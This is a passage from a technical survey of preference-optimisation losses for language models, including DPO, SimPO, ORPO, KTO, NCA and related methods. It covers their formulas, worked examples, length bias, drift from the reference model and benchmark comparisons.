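They then trained Llama-3.2-3B for one pass at a beta of 0.05, on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues for the first column below and on UltraFeedback for the other two. The last row shows their method, IS-DPO.

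| Method | Dialogues, wins against preferred answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with SFT term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

At this ordinary setting, χPO did better than DPO on one measure and worse on two. Independent evidence therefore supports χPO's robustness to a small beta, but not a general improvement in quality.

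IS-DPO keeps DPO's score and KL divergence, and addresses the weak restraint by weighting the pairs. Nguyen and colleagues trace over-optimisation to the mismatch that Tang and colleagues found between DPO's implicit penalty and the KL divergence. Sampling new answers from the policy would correct this but would take much more computation. They instead multiply each pair's loss by the product of its two probability ratios, up to a cap, which approximates an average over the current policy's answers. In the worked pair, the product is $e^{-14}$, less than one millionth, so the pair has almost no influence. As more pairs drop out, training stops without anyone having to choose a stopping point. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also keeps the KL divergence but adjusts beta for each pair, raising it where the model's preference between the two answers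 is unclear.

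## The view that the reference model and raw answer length mislead training

The remedies for over-optimisation described so far keep the reference model and change how strongly it restrains the policy. Other researchers think the reference model is part of the problem. They also object that DPO's score depends on the length of the answer, because it is a sum over tokens. Their best-known method, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

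### How a sum over tokens favours length

An answer's log-probability is a sum of one negative term per token, so a long answer nearly always has a lower total than a short one. DPO subtracts the reference model's total, which removes most of this effect, but the resulting log-ratio is still a sum over tokens. If training makes every token 5% more likely, the log-ratio of a 50-token answer rises by 2.4 and that of a 150-token answer by 7.3. When the preferred answer is the longer one, DPO can therefore widen the margin by making every token slightly more likely, without learning what made that answer better. Long answers also contribute more to each update, because their gradients add up over more tokens.

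Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Preferred answers average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the helpful-and-harmless dialogues, compared with 38 and 35 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller beta made them even longer.

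The small bias in the data can't account for this by itself. DPO's score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on answers that the trained model wrote. The score's length bias therefore appears mainly on text unlike the training data, as over-optimisation does.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest why the effect runs in one direction. If the preferred answer is longer, DPO mostly raises its probability, and the model learns to write longer answers. If the rejected answer is longer, DPO mostly lowers its probability, which doesn't teach the model to write the shorter one. Their derivation compares the slopes of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. Those slopes are equal when taken with respect to log-probabilities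 instead, so the argument is suggestive at best.

### A length penalty and length-normalised DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the price of each one. The derivation then runs as before. Solving for the reward gives DPO's usual expression plus $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

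$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big].$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1. The gradient weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27, because length already explains part of the preference. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. A general formula in *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the penalty from the score, which would give more weight to pairs with a longer preferred answer.

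At the same beta, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate. At the same average length, R-DPO's win rate was higher than DPO's by almost 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. This was because DPO could produce short answers only with a large beta, which also limited other improvements.

Results with the length penalty also suggest that DPO's early peak in quality may come partly from GPT-4's bias toward long answers. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. These experiments used one small model and two datasets.

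Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}h_\theta(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}h_\theta(y_l)\right)\right].$$

An answer three times as long no longer gets three times the score for the same change per token. But beta has to be much larger. If both answers in the worked pair have 200 tokens, their log-ratios of $-2$ and $-12$ differ by only 0.05 per token, and a margin of 1 requires a beta of 20. Zhao and colleagues found that this version wrote shorter answers than DPO at every beta they tried.

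Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that go past the length of the shorter one. It multiplies their log-probabilities by a number between 0 and 1 and counts all other tokens in full. On models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this cut answer length by 10% to 40% compared with DPO.

### SimPO's score and target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, go further and remove the reference model. Their score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the policy, multiplied by beta, and the loss requires a margin of at least $\gamma$:

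$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,a_\theta(y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 0.5 to reach the target, so a typical token of the preferred answer is about 1.65 times as likely as one of the rejected answer.

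Take two invented answers to the same prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 150 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −60 | −120 |
| Average log-probability | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Typical token probability | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SimPO's score, $\beta=2$ | −2.4 | −1.6 |

A has the higher sum, but B has the higher average. If people preferred A, a reference-free loss on the sums, with a beta of 0.1, would start from a margin of 6 and a gradient weight of 0.002, so the model would learn almost nothing from the pair. SimPO would start from a margin of $-0.8$, which is 1.8 short of the target, and give the pair a weight of 0.86. If people preferred B, the loss on the sums would start from a margin of $-6$ and raise B's probability sharply just to offset its length.

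Meng and colleagues argue mainly that training should rank answers by the quantity that guides generation. DPO's score compares the policy with the reference model, but the trained model doesn't use the reference model when it generates text. Suppose the reference model gave the two 200-token answers in the worked pair log-probabilities of $-240$ (preferred) and $-180$ (rejected), and the policy now gives them $-242$ and $-192$. DPO's margin is 1, so it counts the pair as correctly ranked, although the policy is still $e^{50}$ times more likely to write the rejected answer. SimPO's margin is $-0.5$, so it counts the pair as wrongly ranked. Such mismatches were common in practice. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

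The argument is imprecise. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO's ranking as matching the likelihood ranking at generation time, which is true of the average log-probability per token but not of the total. Some decoding methods rank candidates by the average, but when a model samples one token at a time, the total determines how likely it is to write a whole answer. RLHF's best policy also doesn't have to make every preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, since an excellent answer can remain rare if the reference model hardly ever gives it.

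### The reported gains

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in four main settings. In the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a base model on dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they took a finished chat model, sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used PairRM, a small reward model, to pick the best and worst. They later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and added Gemma 2.

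| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 48.2% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 36.5% |
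| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 67.8% | 72.4% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is consistent, at 3.8 to 6.4 points, but on Arena-Hard it nearly disappears for the three strongest starting points. The largest gain on Arena-Hard was 7.5 points, for Llama 3 Base, but the answers were also 25% longer than DPO's, and the benchmark's standard version doesn't correct for length.

SimPO also had a larger hyperparameter search, with 12 combinations of beta and $\gamma$ against three values of beta for DPO. The larger search can't fully explain SimPO's lead, because R-DPO also had 12 combinations and still trailed SimPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the four main settings. Human votes on Chatbot Arena offer some support for SimPO too. SimPO training moved Gemma 2 9B from 36th place to 25th, the highest position for any model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024.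 No DPO-trained counterpart was included, so it is unclear whether the gain came from SimPO in particular or from preference training in general.

Taking SimPO apart shows which of its changes matter. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO, length-normalised | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
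| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without a target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO is worse than DPO and tends to produce long, repetitive text. On Mistral Base, where the preferred answers are often the longer ones, normalising DPO by length gives almost all of SimPO's gain while keeping the reference model. On Mistral Instruct, where the two answers have similar lengths, the same change makes DPO worse, and only SimPO improves on standard DPO. The case for length normalisation is therefore strong when the data has a length bias, but the case for removing the reference model depends mainly on the Instruct results. The Tülu developers later adopted length normalisation too.

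Removing the reference model also saves time and memory. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory than with a standard DPO implementation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the memory saving for a 70-billion-parameter model as 70 to 140 gigabytes. However, DPO needs no more memory than SimPO if a developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities before training.

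### CPO and ORPO: reference-free losses with an SFT term

SimPO was not the first method without a reference model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to train translation models without DPO's doubled memory and computation. Their method, CPO, replaces the reference model with a uniform one that gives every answer the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, leaving the summed log-probabilities. An SFT term keeps the preferred answers likely:

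$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)+\ell_\theta(y_w)\Big],\qquad \ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

To justify the replacement, Xu and colleagues considered DPO with an ideal reference model that already writes answers exactly like the preferred ones, which makes the reference model the policy's target rather than its starting point. They proved that CPO's first term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the loss of this version of DPO, so lowering that term lowers the bound.

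They trained on about 20,000 translation pairs in ten directions, updating 0.1% of a 13-billion-parameter model's weights. The resulting model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions on several test sets. In their main comparison, though, two of the three models used to score the translations had also been used to choose the preferred translations for training.

CPO still uses the sum of token log-probabilities, so it remains sensitive to length. It beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in only one of Meng and colleagues' four main settings, and its answers there were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

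Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also remove the separate SFT stage. They noticed that when a model imitates preferred answers, rejected answers become more likely too, because both are in the same general style. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) therefore adds a mild penalty to ordinary SFT. Let $\bar p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the typical token probability, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, and let $o(y)=\bar p(y)/(1-\bar p(y))$ be the corresponding odds. The loss is the SFT term plus $\lambda$ times the penalty:

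$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\bar p(y_w)+\lambda\log\Big(1+\frac{o(y_l)}{o(y_w)}\Big)\Big].$$

For answers A and B above, the odds are 0.43 and 0.82. If people preferred B, the logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.64 and the penalty is 0.42. At $\lambda=0.1$, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the penalty adds 0.04 to the loss and the SFT term adds 0.8, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. Zhao and colleagues showed that ORPO's penalty is close to a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference model and with beta equal to $1/(1-\bar p(y_l))$. This beta grows as the rejected answer becomes more likely.

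Llama 2 7B, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, scored 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.7% for Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Mistral 7B trained the same way scored 11.3%, or 12.2% with cleaned data, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-Beta, a DPO-trained model with the same base. The standard error is about 1 point, so the Mistral models are effectively tied. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 with SFT and DPO, the model produced text they couldn't evaluate, which suggests a faulty baseline. ORPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings.

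### AlphaPO and SimPER: other functions of the average

SimPO's score is the logarithm of $\bar p$. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replaced the logarithm with a family of curves borrowed from the alpha-divergences in f-DPO:

$$s_\alpha(y)=\beta\,\frac{1-\bar p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. The push on an answer's average log-probability is multiplied by $\bar p^{-\alpha}$, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes harder on unlikely answers. At $\alpha=0.25$, the factor is 1.35 for answer A and 1.22 for answer B. If people preferred A, which the policy ranks second, the upward push on A exceeds the downward push on B. In SimPO, the two are equal per token. Gupta and colleagues proved that with a large $\alpha$ of either sign, the gradient also vanishes on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so the shape of the score can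 itself limit further training on those pairs.

A small positive $\alpha$ worked best. With PairRM labels, Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with AlphaPO reached 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after length control, against 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO. On Gemma 2, AlphaPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly behind on Arena-Hard. AlphaPO requires tuning $\alpha$ along with the learning rate, beta and $\gamma$.

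Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, went the other way and removed every setting from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\bar p(y_w)+\bar p(y_l)\big].$$

The quantity $\bar p$ is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Because the loss has no logistic function, the gradient with respect to each answer's average log-probability is proportional to $\bar p$, so it shrinks as a rejected answer becomes unlikely. In DPO and SimPO, the gradients for both answers shrink only when the margin grows. Xiao and colleagues expect scaling by $\bar p$ to stop rejected answers from dominating the updates. In their experiments on Mistral 7B, the preferred answers lost less probability than with SimPO.

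The SimPER paper reports gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over earlier methods and the best average rank across ten other benchmarks, using five base models. These results are in tension with AlphaPO's. SimPER's score is the same as AlphaPO's at $\alpha=-1$, apart from a constant and beta, yet Gupta and colleagues found that negative values of $\alpha$ did worse than small positive ones. They kept the logistic link and the target margin, which may explain the difference, but none of these papers separates the two effects.

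### What limits drift without a reference model

SimPO's loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 100, and the loss is the same whether all of that gap was present in the starting model or none of it was.

Meng and colleagues nonetheless found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, a varied dataset and language models' general resistance to forgetting, and they train for only one pass. The logistic function also helps because the gradient fades once the margin is well past $\gamma$, and a larger beta makes it fade at a smaller gap. Gupta and colleagues saw the divergence rise and then level off for both SimPO and AlphaPO. More divergence didn't reliably improve answers, so they recommend choosing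 the stopping point carefully.

The learning rate matters a great deal, as Meng and colleagues discovered after users complained that their Llama 3 model had become worse at mathematics. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct again at lower rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
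|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The model that achieved the headline result of 53.7% had thus lost a quarter of its score in mathematics. DPO also lowered GSM8K scores in this setting. Gemma 2 kept its abilities at every learning rate tested, but Meng and colleagues could not explain why.

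An SFT term is another possible anchor. It pulls the policy towards the preferred answers in the dataset, so it is useful only as far as those answers are worth imitating. Adding one to SimPO on the same Llama model restored much of the lost mathematical ability but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### Objections, and the reference model that SimPO implies

Critics object that SimPO is sensitive to tuning. The best $\gamma$ in Meng and colleagues' four main settings ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, beyond both ends of their recommended range, and with ArmoRM labels they used a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3. Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO's MT-Bench scores varied widely with $\gamma$ and that the best value differed between models. They proposed SimPER in response, although its users still have to choose a learning rate. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ needs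 manual tuning, but reply that every method they tested, including DPO, depended heavily on its settings.

A deeper objection to SimPO is that, unlike DPO, it doesn't follow from a regularised objective. Meng and colleagues chose its score because it resembles the quantity used in generation. They concede that the method needs more theory, and that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. The lack of theory is a smaller disadvantage than it might seem, because DPO over-optimises too.

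One way to restore the link is to read SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, as Xu and colleagues did for CPO. If the reference model gives every token the same probability, its average log-probability is the same for all answers and cancels from length-normalised DPO, leaving SimPO with $\gamma=0$. But a uniform reference doesn't safeguard fluency, because the KL divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty favours randomness. Under the RLHF objective with a uniform reference over the $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers, a single good answer would need a reward $216\beta$ higher than every other answer's to receive half the probability. Trained models don't write random strings, because they start from an SFT model and training stops early.

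The target margin suggests a more favourable reading. DPO's margin can be split into the policy's own part and the reference model's part:

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\gamma_{\text{ref}},\qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO therefore also has a target margin, which differs from pair to pair. With the log-probabilities assumed above for the worked pair, the target is $-6$, so DPO sets a lower target where the reference model was most wrong. SimPO sets the same target for every pair, which Gupta and colleagues consider more robust when the reference model poorly reflects the preferences in the data. Zhao and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as standing for an imaginary reference model that already ranks every pair correctly by a fixed amount.

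A constant target has its own weakness, because it requires the same separation between two nearly equal answers as between a good one and a bad one. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for DPO, IPO and f-DPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal, because it pushes the policy away from the reference model everywhere. Replacing the reference model with a constant doesn't make the loss any more selective about where it changes the policy.

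Zhao and colleagues took a weighted average of the SFT model's target and a constant one. Putting all the weight on the constant gives SimPO, and putting it all on the SFT model's target gives length-normalised DPO. A mixture did better on AlpacaEval 2 than either method alone, which suggests that the SFT model provides useful information about individual pairs that SimPO does not use.

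## The view that answers should be judged one at a time

SimPO and most of the other losses discussed so far depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. They need two answers to every prompt, and they don't change if both scores rise or fall by the same amount. Supporters of pointwise losses, which give each answer its own term, object to one or both of these features. The best-known pointwise loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), doesn't need pairs.

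### KTO and prospect theory

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to train on single answers labeled good or bad, such as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took the shape of their loss function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this account, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, each further dollar matters less to them, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, the median person values a gain of 100 dollars at about 58 and a loss of 100 dollars at about $-129$.

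KTO puts an answer's log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ in place of the money. It also replaces the original power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. The value of a labelled answer is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if it is bad,}\end{cases}$$

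and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than that average. If the model makes desirable answers more likely in a crude way that also raises the divergence, the loss doesn't improve.

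Measuring $z_0$ properly would require sampling new answers at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. All the examples in the batch share this biased estimate, and training treats it as a constant. They suggest that a developer can set $z_0$ to zero if the model has already learned to imitate the good answers through SFT.

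The two weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making $\lambda_D$ times the number of good answers 1 to 1.5 times as large as $\lambda_U$ times the number of bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. Raheja and Pochhi describe KTO's loss as asymmetric because people dislike losses more than they like gains. But the default weights are equal and the recommended range favors gains, so the link to human psychology is looser than KTO's name suggests.

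### A gradient that fades in both directions

The strength with which KTO pushes on an answer's log-probability is

$$\beta\,\lambda_y\,\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big),\qquad z=\beta\big(h_\theta(y)-z_0\big).$$

The table compares this with DPO's gradient weight, leaving out beta and setting $\lambda_y$ to 1. The first column is a good answer's value of $z$ for KTO and the margin for DPO.

| Position | KTO | DPO |
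|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both DPO and KTO give little weight to examples that the policy already gets right. They differ on those it gets badly wrong, to which DPO gives the most weight and KTO almost none. If someone clicked thumbs-up by mistake on a terrible answer, that answer soon has little effect on KTO training. However, the same is true of a correctly labelled but difficult example. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit as a result, and suggest a smaller beta and more passes through the data. For a good answer whose log-ratio is 50 below the reference point, halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the gradient about five times larger.

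Every log-ratio is zero when training begins, so every example starts at the peak of the curve. KTO ignores an answer if training on other examples has moved its log-ratio far in the wrong direction, not just because the starting model gave it a low probability.

The shape of KTO's loss also affects examples on which people disagree. With equal weights, the loss is the absolute error of a forecast that the answer is good, and absolute error favours exaggerated forecasts. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. With a beta of 1, DPO's best policy raises A's probability to 27%. KTO keeps raising it, however rare B becomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage, because DPO can end up favouring the answer that most people rejected, but they concede that always siding with the majority conflicts with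 many theories of fairness.

### KTO's results

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with good answers from the data. KTO received each preference pair as two separate examples, one good and one bad. After SFT, it did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, it beat DPO on all three Llama models, partly because the DPO models' answers became rambling, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

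They then discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. In another test, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's 65.2% of the time after KTO and 60.0% after DPO. With only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, KTO scored 63.1%. These differences are within the margins of error, but the gap was larger and statistically significant when people judged the answers, with 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO over 214 comparisons each.

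A further experiment used UltraFeedback and the SFT model behind Zephyr-Beta. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 39.0% | 46.3% | 6.4% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% | 7.8% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% | 12.5% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% | 11.6% |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 49.5% | 49.0% | 12.1% |
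| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5% | 43.2% | 7.4% |

The version in the last row still judges answers one at a time, but it uses $-\log\sigma$, the same curve as DPO, so its gradient stays strong on answers that are badly wrong. Nearly all of KTO's lead disappears, so the fading gradient seems to matter more here than the pointwise form. The Savage loss works on pairs and has a similar fading gradient, but it did no better than other losses in Tang and colleagues' summarisation tests. The benefit may therefore depend on the data, and UltraFeedback's machine-written labels may contain enough errors for a fading gradient to help.

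### What fixes the level of a score

In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ determines whether a score counts as high or low. Three other methods set the level differently, partly to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling during training.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, trains the policy through a guessing task. Someone draws an answer either from the reference model or from the best policy $\pi^*$, with equal chances, and the model has to guess which. The right probability for $\pi^*$ is $\sigma\big(\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$. This involves a single answer, so $Z(x)$ has nothing to cancel against and the level of the score matters. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for DPO's scores, beta times the log-ratios. The loss for a pair is then

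$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l).$$

The preferred answer appears in two terms of the loss, one that raises its score and one that lowers it. They balance when $\sigma(s_w)=2/3$, at a score of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The rejected answer appears only in a term that lowers its score. NCA can also use numerical ratings of several answers to a prompt, with each answer's weight growing with its rating.

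Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) sets targets directly. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, treat a preferred answer as having a reward of $\tfrac12$ and a rejected one a reward of $-\tfrac12$, and add a squared penalty for missing the corresponding log-ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(h_w-h_l)+\Big(h_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(h_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios. The first term is pairwise, but its slope never exceeds 1. At a beta of 0.1, each squared term starts with a slope of 10, so Cal-DPO behaves almost entirely like a pointwise loss.

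Anchored preference optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, measures scores from zero, their value in the starting model. It has two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(s_w)-\sigma(s_w-s_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer's probability more. Apart from a constant, the APO-zero loss is the same as the KTO loss on paired data when KTO uses equal weights and a reference point of zero.

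With a beta of 0.1, the methods push quite differently on the worked pair, whose log-ratios are $-2$ and $-12$. A positive push raises the answer's probability.

| Method | Aim for the preferred log-ratio | Aim for the rejected log-ratio | Push on preferred | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | +0.027 | −0.027 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$, APO-zero | Above 0 | Below 0 | +0.025 | −0.018 |
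| NCA | 6.9 | As low as possible | +0.032 | −0.012 |
| Cal-DPO | 5 | −5 | +14 | +14 |
| APO-down | Below 0 | Further below 0 | −0.005 | −0.020 |

Cal-DPO raises the probability of even the rejected answer, because that answer's log-ratio has fallen below its target. Because the numbers in that row are large, Cal-DPO also needs very different settings from the other methods.

A policy cannot reach some of these targets. If the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, preferred answers make up half of what it writes, so no policy can more than double their probability on average, which is a log-ratio of at most 0.69. NCA's target equals this limit when beta is 1, the only value at which its derivation is exact. At a beta of 0.1, NCA's target requires preferred answers to become about 1,000 times as likely, and Cal-DPO's requires 148 times. A policy can achieve such increases on answers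 that it has memorised or that came from another source, but not on preferred answers in general.

The reported gains are largest in mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems and averaged their scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 24.5% to 25.5% with DPO and to 35.7% with NCA. The larger model, which had already been trained to imitate the preferred solutions, started at 56.3% and fell to 50.1% with DPO but rose to 57.9% with NCA. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA where the preferred answer is usually correct and worth copying, and DPO for open-ended tasks where it is only the better of two.

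NCA also reportedly outperforms DPO on MT-Bench. Trained on four rated answers per prompt from UltraFeedback, it scored 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on pairs. The gain probably comes from the extra ratings rather than from constraining the level of the answers' scores, because InfoNCA, which extends DPO to several rated answers without that constraint, scored 7.63.

Xiao and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Zephyr's SFT model from 28.1% to 34.9% with Cal-DPO, while DPO lowered it to 21.8%. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained that model on UltraFeedback, but found that DPO slightly improved its score. Part of Cal-DPO's advantage in the first comparison may therefore come from a poor DPO run.

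### Data better or worse than the model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that how likely the preferred answer should become depends on where it came from. Suppose that the preferred answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the model being trained already writes answers that deserve 9. Making the preferred answers more likely would then make the model worse, even though the preferences are correct. This concern is realistic because models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. It also applies to KTO, because an answer that is a good example for a weak model may be a bad one for a strong model.

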